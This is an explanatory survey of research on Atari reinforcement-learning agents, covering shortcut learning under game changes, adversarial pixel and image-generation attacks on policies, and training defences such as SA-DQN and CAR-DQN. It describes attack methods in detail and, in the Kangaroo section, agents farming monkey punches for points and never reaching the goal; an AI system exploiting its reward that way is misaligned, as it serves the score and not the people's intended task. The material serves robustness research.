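The masked agents did surprisingly well in Pong. With white boxes, PPO's score fell only from 19 to 12 against the lazy opponent, while ordinary PPO's fell from 18 to −15. The opponent's paddle was visible in both cases, so the masked agents could have copied it too. Perhaps a steady white box makes the ball as easy to follow as the paddle. But the masked agents also trained for only 40 million frames, a fifth as long as the ordinary agents, and longer training might have made them more dependent on the shortcut.

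### Easier for people, harder for the agent

A change to a game can make it easier for people and harder for an agent. In the *HackAtari* paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames, some on each original game and some on its variation. At least three people also played each game. The table gives average scores.

| Change | PPO trained on original: original → changed | PPO trained on changed game | People: original → changed |
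|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Frostbite: still ice | 313 → 265 | 991 | 4,916 → 29,360 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 → 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
| Boxing: only one arm | 91 → 2 | 82 | 1 → −13 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 → 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

In the first four games, agents trained on the changed version did well on it, so the transferred agents' low scores reflect what they had learned rather than how hard the new game was. This holds even for one-armed Boxing, which people found harder.

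In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, people did five to seven times better without the dangers, but agents trained on the safe versions scored nothing. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to free her joey, and she earns points by punching the monkeys that get in her way. Without the monkeys, the remaining points are harder to find by chance. Random play scores 0, so an untrained agent gets no reward to learn from. People, by contrast, have the game's instructions and know what a ladder is for.

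The monkeys were also the trained agents' main source of points. According to Delfosse and colleagues' work on SCoBots, punching monkeys on the bottom floor of Kangaroo earns more in total than climbing up to the joey, so agents tend to stay there and punch. Without the monkeys, DQN loses those points, and its score falls from 9,669 to 19.

The Pong agent had the right goal but followed the wrong cue, whereas the Kangaroo agent's problem was its reward. It collected the points it was trained to collect, but the game's scoring didn't match the story in the manual. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their SCoBots completed the level, so in this case a better reward fixed the problem.

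Seaquest has a similar problem. The player commands a submarine, shooting enemies and rescuing divers, and agents score mainly by shooting. Without enemies, they would have to score by rescuing divers, which they had little reason to practise. In River Raid, restricted firing also removes the usual way to score and rewards dodging instead. People did better in these games, but that doesn't show that the agent's old policy should still have worked.

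The evidence of shortcuts is stronger when the same behaviour still earns points in the changed game. An agent can score in Space Invaders the same way after a shield moves three pixels, and crossing the road in Freeway is just as valuable when the cars stop. Pong provides even stronger evidence because a fresh agent learned the changed game easily and researchers could identify the missing cue.

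### Rebuilt games

The newest tests, from 2026, use the games that Delfosse and colleagues rewrote for *JAXtari*. The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of these games for 10 million steps, using three random seeds, and then tested them on changed versions for ten playthroughs per seed. Performance rarely improved, and the drops amounted to collapses, in several games even when a change only swapped an object's image.

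In Kangaroo, the researchers centred the ladders, replaced them with ropes, or made a normally harmless bell kill the player. In Pong, they gave the opponent random movements as well as lazy ones, which is another way to break the link between its paddle and the ball.

Not all of these changes make a game easier, so the overall result is less specific than the one from simplifications alone. Making a bell deadly, for example, reverses its meaning, and an agent that touches it isn't relying on a shortcut in any useful sense. The researchers therefore separate changes to the picture, the dynamics and the reward, and distinguish easier games from harder ones.

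The agents also trained without sticky actions, unlike those of Blüml and colleagues. This made the games more predictable and may have made the agents more brittle, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The rebuilt games also aren't exact copies. The researchers checked them by having language models compare the code with the original manuals and having people play both versions side by side. PPO had similar learning curves and final scores of the same order of magnitude in both versions, and agents found the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

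The rebuilt games run much faster because thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. Training PPO from pixels for 100 million steps takes 32 minutes on average. At that speed, researchers could train a fresh agent on every changed game and learn which ones are really easier for the agent.

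## How small pixel perturbations change the chosen action

Most of the failures described so far involved visible changes to the screen, but an adversarial perturbation of the network's input is often too small for a person to notice.

Random pixel changes of the same size as adversarial ones do almost no harm. Adversarial changes work because the attacker computes them from a network, and the basic calculation is short.

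### Many small pushes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, to attack networks that classify images. They began with a linear function, which multiplies each input by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a small amount *η<sub>i</sub>* to each input, the output changes by the sum of all the *w<sub>i</sub>η<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose that no input may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The output rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε:

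$$\eta = \epsilon \operatorname{sign}(w) \qquad\qquad \sum_i w_i \eta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the mean absolute weight. The budget limits the change to each input separately, but the effects add up, so the output can change more when there are more inputs.

An Atari agent has 28,224 inputs. Suppose the gap between two of its Q-values is a linear function of these inputs, with a mean absolute weight of 0.01. If ε is 0.001, the aligned perturbation moves the gap by 0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224, or about 0.28. In the invented Pong example from the start, the Q-value for moving up was 0.02 higher than for staying put and 0.15 higher than for moving down, so a shift of 0.28 would reverse either ordering.

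Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.001. Most of the effects cancel out, because a sum of *n* random signs typically grows only with the square root of *n*. If all the weights are the same size, the gap typically moves by 0.001 × 0.01 × √28,224, or about 0.0017, too little to overturn even the lead of 0.02. The earlier perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount but typically has 168 times the effect.

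A trained network is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is close enough over short distances, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly in order to make training easier. FGSM therefore treats the network as linear around the current input *x* and replaces the weights with a gradient:

$$\eta = \epsilon \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

*J* is a loss that is low when the network's output matches the label *y*. Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of *J* with respect to the input, so the attacker needs only one backward pass through the network.

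### Applying the method to a policy

An image classifier has a correct label for every training picture, but nobody has a list of correct moves in Pong. Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained agent plays well and used its own preferred action, *a*\*, as the label. The loss is then

$$J = -\ln \pi(a^* \mid x)$$

where π(*a*\* | *x*) is the probability of that action. Raising *J* makes the action less likely. This works directly for A3C, which outputs probabilities.

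DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so that action has a probability of exactly 1. The probability stays at 1 until another action has a higher Q-value, then drops to 0. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore zero at almost every input, so an attacker can't use it to decide how to change them.

Huang and colleagues got around this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

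$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}$$

The Q-values 2.10, 2.08 and 1.95 become probabilities of 0.352, 0.345 and 0.303. These change smoothly with the input, so the loss has a usable gradient:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid x)\,\big(\nabla_x Q(x,b) - \nabla_x Q(x,a^*)\big)$$

Each term points in the direction that raises another action's value relative to that of the preferred action. If there are only two actions, the sum has a single nonzero term, and its sign is the sign of the gradient of the gap, as in the example above. The softmax is used only to compute the perturbation, and the DQN chooses actions as before.

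This version of the attack pushes the agent away from its preferred action without targeting a particular alternative. In the Pong example, the agent may then stay put, which could be harmless, or move down, which could be a serious mistake.

### Three ways to spend the budget

FGSM limits the change to each input separately, which is a limit on the L∞ norm of the change. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting two other measures of the change's size. In the formulas below, *d* is the number of inputs and *g* is the gradient of the loss.

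| Norm | Limit | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | No input changes by more than ε | η = ε sign(*g*) |
| L2 | The square root of the summed squared changes is at most ε√*d* | η = ε√*d* · *g* / ‖*g*‖₂ |
| L1 | The absolute changes add up to at most ε*d* | Change the inputs with the largest gradients as far as possible until the budget runs out |

Under the L2 limit, inputs with steeper gradients change more. Under the L1 limit, only the inputs with the steepest gradients change, and they change as much as possible. With ε at 0.001, the total change can be at most 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28. Changing an input from black to white uses 1 of that total, so the attacker can completely change only about 28 inputs, an average of seven pixels in each of the four frames.

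If every weight in the worked example were the same size, all three perturbations would move the gap by about 0.28. In practice some inputs matter more than others. If the 28 most influential inputs had weights of 0.1, changing them completely would move the gap by 2.8.

Huang and colleagues also matched the budgets in a way that favours the L1 attack. Any perturbation within the L∞ limit is also within the L2 limit, and any within the L2 limit is also within the L1 limit. For a linear function, the best L1 perturbation therefore does at least as much damage as the best L2 or L∞ perturbation.

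### Results on four games

Huang and colleagues tested DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. They used the same network design for all three algorithms and tested them on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command.

The researchers trained five policies for each game and algorithm, starting from different random weights. They kept those that scored within 80 percent of the maximum over the last ten training iterations, up to three per combination. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one policy that qualified. Each reported score is an average over ten playthroughs with a perturbation at every step.

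All the policies were vulnerable. In many cases, an L∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the score by 50 percent or more. At the same ε, L1 perturbations lowered scores the most, as expected from the nested budgets.

In one Pong example, the L1 attack on a DQN added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. The attack changed the pixels that would most reduce the agent's preference for the correct move. It had no information about what a ball is, but together the changes looked like one. This suggests that the network's choice of move depends on the ball's position, at least on that screen.

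DQN was the most susceptible of the three algorithms, especially to L∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Differences in training might explain part of this. TRPO and A3C each trained for 200 million steps, while DQN trained for two days on a different kind of machine and may have had less experience. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, since each combination of algorithm and game had only one to three policies.

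### Attacking a policy without its weights

These attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker had the target network's weights. In Huang and colleagues' black-box attacks, the attacker didn't have the weights but could still use the game, so it could train its own policy, compute perturbations for that policy and apply them to the target.

The attack weakened as the attacker knew less about the target policy. Perturbations computed on a policy trained with the same algorithm but from different random weights did less damage than white-box ones, and those computed on a policy trained with another algorithm did even less. In most games, however, even these lowered the score substantially, especially with larger perturbation budgets. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that attacks built for A2C also lower the returns of other algorithms but have to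 be applied more often.

Unlike the other perturbations, L1 perturbations worked nearly as well for most games and algorithms when computed from another algorithm's policy as when computed with full access to the target policy. A likely reason is that they change a few pixels by large amounts and can create something like a fake ball, which would confuse any agent that tracks the ball. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels depends more on the details of one network's weights.

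### Smaller than one level of brightness

An ordinary digital image stores brightness in 256 levels, which are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level. For example, adding 0.001 to a pixel at level 76 brings it to about level 76.26, which rounds back to 76. If the agent rounded its input to 8 bits just before the network, the perturbation would disappear.

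Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should ignore pixel differences this small because the image format discards them. A network that changes its action in response to them is using input that carries no information about the game.

However, this perturbation would be very hard to use in an attack, because nobody could show it on a screen or save it in an ordinary image file. The attacker would have to change the numbers after the program has shrunk and rescaled the picture, and someone with that much access could probably replace the agent's actions instead. Huang and colleagues suggest that attackers might perturb real objects, for example by painting a road surface, but that would take much larger changes. Their result at 0.001 is more useful for understanding the function the network has learned than for judging a practical threat.

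This objection does not apply to larger perturbations. A budget of 0.007 is nearly two brightness levels, and some attacks change a few pixels by many levels.

### Random noise and repeated perturbations

The worked example implies that random noise should need a far larger change per pixel than an aligned perturbation to have the same effect. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared the two on an A3C agent playing Pong from 42-by-42-pixel frames. They drew each pixel's noise uniformly between 0 and a maximum. The noise had little effect with a maximum of 0.02 but did severe damage at 0.05. FGSM, which produces an aligned perturbation, was effective at 0.001.

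Under the linear model, an aligned perturbation of 42 × 42 = 1,764 inputs should have √1,764 = 42 times the effect of one with random signs, which roughly fits these results. But the noise only made pixels brighter, so part of the damage at 0.05 may have come from the added brightness rather than the randomness.

Kos and Song also tested how often an attacker has to perturb the frames. Perturbing only every tenth frame was not very effective. But when they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between, the attack worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. The direction of a harmful perturbation evidently changes slowly from frame to frame, at least in Pong.

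Researchers mapped the A3C agent's choices around a single frame to see how close other actions lie. They moved the input by various amounts in the FGSM direction and in a random direction at right angles to it, sampled the policy seven times at each point and recorded the most common action. The map showed small patches of different actions side by side, even after they counted buttons that do the same thing as one action. Some of this patchiness may be chance, because A3C samples its actions according to their probabilities, and when two are almost equally likely, seven samples can easily favour either one.

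### Why the moment matters

Suppose the ball in Pong will reach the agent's side in 20 decisions and the paddle has to move up five steps. Each wrong move uses up two decisions, one for the move itself and one to undo it. The agent has 15 decisions to spare, so it can make seven wrong moves and still reach the ball. If the ball is only six decisions away and the paddle still has five steps to go, a single wrong move loses the point.

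The gap between the Q-values of different actions reflects how much the choice of action affects the agent's estimated return. When the ball is far away, moving up and moving down have almost the same value because the agent can still correct a mistake. Just before contact, the gap may be as large as the difference in value between winning and losing the point. An attacker can use these estimates to find the moments when the choice of action matters most.

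Kos and Song perturbed a frame only when A3C's estimate of the state's value was above 1.4, which they took as a sign that the agent was close to earning a reward. This was very effective with about 120 perturbations per game. Perturbing every tenth frame did much less harm, even though it used about 125.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based the timing on how strongly the agent prefers one action. They attacked in state *s* whenever

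$$\max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s) \ge \beta$$

where a softmax turns DQN's Q-values into probabilities and β controls how often the attack occurs. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 25, with the ball far away, had no effect on the score. At step 84, with the ball close, a perturbation changed the agent's move from up to down, and the agent missed.

This timing makes each attack harder, because changing the action takes a larger perturbation when the gap between the agent's Q-values is widest. Lin and colleagues used a stronger method than FGSM, taken from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed to be fast and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. Their method searches for a small perturbation that produces a chosen result, in this case the action with the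 lowest Q-value. The search stopped once no pixel differed from the original by more than 0.007, seven times the budget of 0.001.

"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tested DQN and A3C on Pong, Seaquest, Chopper Command, Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert. On average, attacking 25 percent of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. DQN was more vulnerable than A3C in most games, which agrees with Huang and colleagues, but not in Pong, where they had found DQN especially susceptible. Which algorithm is more vulnerable therefore seems to depend on the attack as well as the agent.

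### Leading the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the agent somewhere specific. Their "enchanting" attack works like this:

1. A separate network learns from recorded play to predict future frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, uses the predictions to see where each would lead, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, and samples again from actions like those.
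3. It perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. After the agent has moved, the attacker plans again from the new state.

Each target was a state reached by taking a random sequence of actions from the same starting point. When the target was less than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

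An attack succeeded if the agent ended up within a set distance of the target picture. The researchers don't report how often an agent would have come that close without an attack, so the 70 percent success rate may include some cases where the agent needed no steering. Reaching the target over dozens of steps would still require far more control than making an agent miss the ball.

### One pixel or one frame in a hundred

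In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for the most limited attack that would still work. They tested agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR on six games. The attacker could not see the network's weights and could change only a few pixels, and only in selected frames. It could, however, give the policy any image and read the probability of each action, which Huang and colleagues' black-box attacker could not do.

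Without a gradient, the attacker has to search by trial and error. Let *o* be the action that the agent would normally take, and δ the change to a few pixels. The search tries to maximize

$$D = \max_{j \neq o} \pi(j \mid s + \delta) - \pi(o \mid s + \delta)$$

If *D* is above zero, another action now ranks above the original one. The search begins with ten random candidates, each specifying the position and new brightness of one or more pixels. It keeps the best two, creates new candidates by mixing and randomly altering existing ones, and repeats. It stops when the action changes or after 400 queries.

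In Breakout, changing one pixel cut the scores of all four agents by more than half. One pixel is about 0.01 percent of a frame, which has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. In Q\*bert, changing two pixels reduced DQN's score from 10,000 to 0. Changing four pixels defeated most of the agents in most of the games.

The linear example shows why changing the action with one pixel requires an unusually influential pixel. With an average weight of 0.01, changing one input from black to white moves the gap by only 0.01, too little to overturn a lead of 0.02. The search can look for a pixel with a much larger effect. The change to that pixel can also be large enough to see, so "small" here refers to the number of pixels changed, not the size of each change.

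Qu and colleagues then used the one-pixel attack only when the agent seemed sure of its choice, as measured by low entropy in its action probabilities. In Breakout, attacking an average of six frames out of 535 reduced DQN's score from 224 to 13.7. PPO also lost much of its score after attacks on 27 frames.

The effect of attacking only six frames, or 1 percent of the total, is less surprising given that a Breakout player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball. Six attacks are little more than one per life, and a wrong move just before the ball arrives ends a rally that might have earned dozens of points.

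DQN seemed to resist the timed attacks better than the other algorithms on Pong and Seaquest, mostly because of how the attacks measure entropy. For example, if three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, the agent strongly prefers the first action in a game where a point is worth 1. But the softmax gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, with a scaled entropy of 0.89, which makes the agent look very unsure. An attacker who waits for low entropy will therefore rarely attack a DQN. Qu and colleagues give a similar explanation.

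Their results also weaken Lin and colleagues' suggestion that stronger agents may be more robust. In Space Invaders, A2C scored higher than DQN without an attack, but its score fell faster as the number of changed pixels grew.

### Stronger attacks since 2017

FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the original input. If the network curves, the gradient soon points in a different direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

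$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big)$$

Here clip<sub>ε</sub> keeps every input within ε of its original value. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared FGSM and PGD with the same budget on a simulated four-legged robot. Random noise lowered the robot's reward by 1.5 percent, FGSM by 13 percent and 20 steps of PGD by 25.5 percent. The robot's input is 34 measurements, not pixels, so these percentages do not carry over to Atari games.

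PGD still treats each frame separately. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a later approach in which the attacker is also a reinforcement learning agent. Its reward is the victim's loss, so it can learn to make a harmless-looking move now if that leads to a bigger loss later. One such method, PA-AD, learns which way to push the victim's policy at each step.

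He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to produce perturbations directly. It learns from 40,000 recorded games in which older attacks or random noise disturbed an agent. For each recorded perturbation, two further networks estimate its advantage *A*, which is how much more harm it did than would be usual in that situation. Since such estimates can be far too high, the method limits them:

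$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

The result stays below 1/λ however large *A* becomes. During an attack, the transformer takes the recent frames, actions and perturbations as input and generates the next perturbation to match the highest advantage it predicts.

He and colleagues compared this attack with earlier ones, including versions of the timed attacks by Kos and Song and by Lin and colleagues. The black-box attacks used a substitute policy trained with a different algorithm. The table gives DQN's average score over ten runs.

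| Attack on DQN | Pong: white-box | Pong: black-box | Breakout: white-box | Breakout: black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 19.8 | 356 | 356 |
| FGSM | −20.3 | 18.4 | 34 | 118 |
| Kos and Song's timing | −18.4 | 18.1 | 31 | 88 |
| Lin and colleagues' timing | −17.9 | 18.1 | 58 | 68 |
| PA-AD | −21.0 | −10.3 | 46 | 98 |
| He and colleagues' attack | −21.0 | −18.3 | 7 | 28 |

With full access to the network, FGSM already makes the Pong agent lose almost every point, so a stronger attack can do little more damage. The new attack has a much larger advantage in the black-box setting, where FGSM perturbations computed from another algorithm's policy barely affect the agent, while the new attack takes it from near-perfect play to near-total defeat. The weak transfer that Huang and colleagues observed was therefore partly due to the limits of their attack, rather than to protection from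 keeping the weights secret.

The new attack also allows larger changes than the smallest attack by Huang and colleagues. Its limit on the total L2 change is 1.5, whereas their ε = 0.001 corresponds to 0.001 × √28,224, or 0.17. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both, the new limit is about nine times as large and equals roughly two brightness levels per pixel, so converting the image to 8 bits would leave most of the perturbation intact.

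The method also needs effective attacks to learn from. When He and colleagues trained it only on random attacks that had done limited damage, DQN's score in Seaquest fell only slightly, from 2,385 to 2,326. Their Q\*bert results need checking because the white-box and black-box averages are identical for every attack, which suggests a copying error. The results for Pong and Breakout are safer to rely on.

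Once trained, the transformer takes 1.6 milliseconds to produce a perturbation for Pong, compared with 5.3 for FGSM in the same tests. An agent that decides every four frames has about 67 milliseconds between decisions, so either attack could run while the agent plays at normal speed.

### Changing what the picture shows

All these attacks limit how much the pixel values can change. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that such attacks rarely change the meaning of the picture. Even when each pixel value can change by up to 15 out of 255 brightness levels, the attack adds visible noise to a driving simulator image but leaves a pedestrian in the same place. Their attack, SHIFT, instead generates a new picture, such as the same street without the pedestrian.

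SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise from a random one. The model is first trained on normal play to generate the next frame of a game from the preceding frames and actions. During an attack, two other signals also guide each denoising step. One steers the image towards frames that would make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the real state. The other, from a network trained on normal frames, steers it towards frames that look like the real game.

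One version of the attack generates each new frame from the real frames, so most of the picture stays accurate. The other builds on frames it generated earlier, so what the agent sees gradually departs from the real game. Both need the agent's policy and the real state, and both can be limited to moments when the gap between the best and worst Q-values is largest, much like the timed attacks of 2017.

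An ordinary DQN scored 21.0 in Pong without an attack. When SHIFT attacked only 25 percent of the steps, the DQN's score fell to −20.8 with the first version of SHIFT and −21.0 with the second. In Freeway, the score fell from 34.1 to 19.6 and 6.2, respectively. SHIFT also defeated DQN agents with several kinds of defence, including some that had withstood attacks with a limited pixel budget.

The second version interferes more than the figure of 25 percent suggests. Between attacks, it keeps showing the agent imaginary frames, because a sudden return to the real game would reveal the attack, so the agent may never see the true screen. The first version shows the real frames between attacks, which may be why the Freeway agent kept more than half its score.

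These failures also have a different cause from those at ε = 0.001, where the agent changes its move even though the picture still shows the ball in the same place. If SHIFT removes a car from the road in Freeway, walking forward is the right response to the picture, and a person looking at the same screen would probably walk forward too.

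## Training policies to withstand perturbed inputs

A training program can search for harmful perturbations as an attacker does and adjust the network until they stop working. This now works well against small pixel changes. An ordinary DQN loses every point in Pong when an attacker can change each pixel by one brightness level, while several newer versions win every point under the same attack. Such training is much less certain to help with changes people can see.

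### A true state and a perturbed one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the problem that most later defences try to solve. The game is in a true state *s*, but the attacker shows the agent another state, ν(*s*). The agent chooses an action from what it sees, and the game then moves on from *s*. In Pong, the ball stays on its real path wherever the picture puts it. The goal is a policy that solves

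$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_{t+1}\right] \qquad \text{with } a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)) \text{ and } \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t)$$

Here π is the policy, ν is the attacker's rule, and *s<sub>t</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* are the true state and the action at step *t*. The reward *r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> follows that action, γ discounts later rewards, and 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes. *B*(*s*) is the set of states that the attacker may show in place of *s*. For Atari games, it contains every image whose input values each differ from the true ones by at most ε. The attacker knows the policy and picks the observation that is worst for the policy.

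For a fixed policy, reinforcement learning can search for the worst attacker, as PA-AD does. Finding the best policy is harder, and Zhang and colleagues proved that one doesn't always exist. Their example has three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a point in state 1, and action 1 earns a point in states 2 and 3. With γ at 0.99, an agent that earns a point at every step collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now let the attacker show any state as any other:

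- The policy that is perfect without an attacker earns 0, because the attacker can always make it choose the wrong action.
- A policy that tosses a coin earns 50 from every state, since it ignores what it sees.
- A policy that always takes action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1.

The agent can guarantee 100 from state 2 only by taking action 1 whatever it sees. That policy earns nothing in state 1, where the coin toss earns 50, so no policy is best from every state.

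Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker can reduce an agent's total discounted reward. The limit is lower when the policy's action probabilities change less within *B*(*s*), but it is very loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no attacker can reduce the total by more than 200, yet the formula multiplies the largest change in probabilities by 19,802. DQN's action probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the theorem is informative for DQN only if the action never changes within *B*(*s*). The theorem still gives a reason to train the agent to keep its action fixed.

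### Retraining on perturbed frames

In the first defences, Kos and Song, and separately Behzadan and Munir, computed perturbations during training and added the perturbed frames to DQN's replay memory, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). Behzadan and Munir's defence raised the agent's Pong score under attack from −21 to −5.

Zhang and colleagues tried this method against ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level, and found no benefit. When they attacked half of the training frames, DQN's clean return fell from 21.0 to 10.1 in Pong and from 34.0 to 25.4 in Freeway. Under attack, it still scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway, the lowest possible scores.

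There are two likely reasons. An agent under attack plays badly, so it earns few rewards to learn from. The stored frames were also perturbed to fool an older version of the network, and the current version may be vulnerable to different perturbations.

### Keeping the best action on top

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN), leaves the game alone during training and adds a penalty to DQN's loss:

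$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{s} \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[\, Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*) \,\big],\ -c \Big\}$$

The sum covers a batch of states from the replay memory. For each state, *a*\* is the action with the highest Q-value on the true image, *ŝ* is any image the attacker could show instead, and *c* is a small positive number. The inner part measures the most by which another action's Q-value can exceed that of *a*\* on any image the attacker could show.

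Suppose an agent in Pong values moving up at 2.10 and staying put at 2.08. On some perturbed image within the budget, the values become 2.06 and 2.12. The penalty is then 0.06, and training changes the weights to reduce it. Once moving up leads by at least *c* on every allowed image, the penalty stays at −*c* and no longer affects the weights. The penalty favours the action the agent currently values most, even if it is a poor move, so the agent still needs DQN's usual loss to learn which moves are good.

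Finding the worst image exactly is too slow, so one version of SA-DQN searches for it with PGD, which may miss it and underestimate the penalty. The other version uses convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds to compute an upper bound on the penalty. In Road Runner, the attack reduced the PGD version's score from 34,032 to 20,402, while the convex relaxation version scored about 44,700 with or without the attack.

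### Certifying an action

The same kind of calculation can guarantee that no attack within the budget will change an action. For example, a network might have a single input *x* and Q-values of 4*x* for moving up and 3*x* for staying put. If the true input is 0.50, the values are 2.0 and 1.5, so the agent moves up.

With a budget of 0.02, the attacker can show any input from 0.48 to 0.52. The Q-value for moving up then lies between 1.92 and 2.08, and the one for staying put lies between 1.44 and 1.56. The ranges don't overlap, so the agent moves up whatever the attacker does.

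With a budget of 0.10, the Q-value ranges from 1.6 to 2.4 for moving up and from 1.2 to 1.8 for staying put. These ranges overlap, but an attack can't make staying put score higher, because the same input determines both values. Staying put minus moving up equals −*x*, which lies between −0.6 and −0.4. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute limits on the difference between two Q-values, which can certify an action even when their separate ranges overlap.

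For a real network, the program computes such limits layer by layer. The method that needs the least computation treats each unit's range as independent of the others, so the ranges can become too wide for the program to certify an action even when it is safe. The certification rate, the share of decisions during play that the program can certify, is therefore a cautious estimate of the share that are safe.

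If every action in a game is certified, the score from that starting point is certified too. Otherwise, a full check has to follow every action the agent might take at each uncertified decision. With 20 such decisions and three possible actions at each, there would be 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, courses of play to check.

A certificate also does not show whether the action is good. An agent that always moves up in Freeway would have a certification rate of 100 percent and score about 23.

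### Whether an optimal policy can be robust

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared SA-DQN with two later methods, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN, and one of their own. RADIAL-DQN adds a training loss built from the limits used in certification. WocaR-DQN is a version of WocaR-RL, a worst-case-aware method that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022. Without running an attacker during training, it also estimates how much return the agent could still expect if an attacker kept misleading it.

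In an invented example, moving up is worth 10 without an attacker and 2 with one, while staying put is worth 9 without an attacker and 8 with one. An ordinary DQN would move up. If training weighted the two conditions equally, moving up would average 6 and staying put 8.5, so the agent would stay put.

Li and colleagues argue that safety usually need not reduce return, although the three-state example assumes that it does. In that example, the attacker could disguise a state as one that needs a different action, but a slightly perturbed Pong frame still shows the ball in the same place, so the best move should be the same. They therefore define a smaller set, *B*\*(*s*), which contains only the images in *B*(*s*) that have the same best action as *s*. The best action is the one with the highest value under *Q*\*, the true optimal Q-values. If the attacker uses only images in *B*\*(*s*), a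 policy that is optimal on every image never changes its action, so it is also the best policy under attack.

That almost follows from the definition, so the argument depends on how often *B*\*(*s*) leaves out images that the attacker could use. Li and colleagues prove that this happens only within ε of a point where two actions tie for best or the optimal values jump, and they argue that such points are rare in complex games. Exact ties are common in Atari games, where several buttons can do the same thing, but they do no harm because the tied actions are equally good. Jumps are a more serious problem, because an attacker can wait for the few moments when they occur. The rules of Pong also don't assign a value to a picture with faint noise added, so *Q*\* for such a picture depends partly on how it is defined.

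If a robust optimal policy exists, why doesn't ordinary DQN find it? Li and colleagues' answer is that DQN reduces its average error. Suppose its values are badly wrong on one image in a million. The average error is tiny, but if those images are scattered so that one lies within ε of every real frame, the attacker can always find one. Limiting the largest error would prevent this. Their method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), approximates that goal with the loss

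$$L = \sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s_i)} \big| y_i - Q(\hat{s}, a_i) \big|$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is DQN's usual target for the *i*th example in the batch. The weights α<sub>i</sub> add up to 1 and are larger for examples with larger errors. SA-DQN is designed to preserve the order of the actions, whereas CAR-DQN is designed to make the Q-value itself correct on every nearby image.

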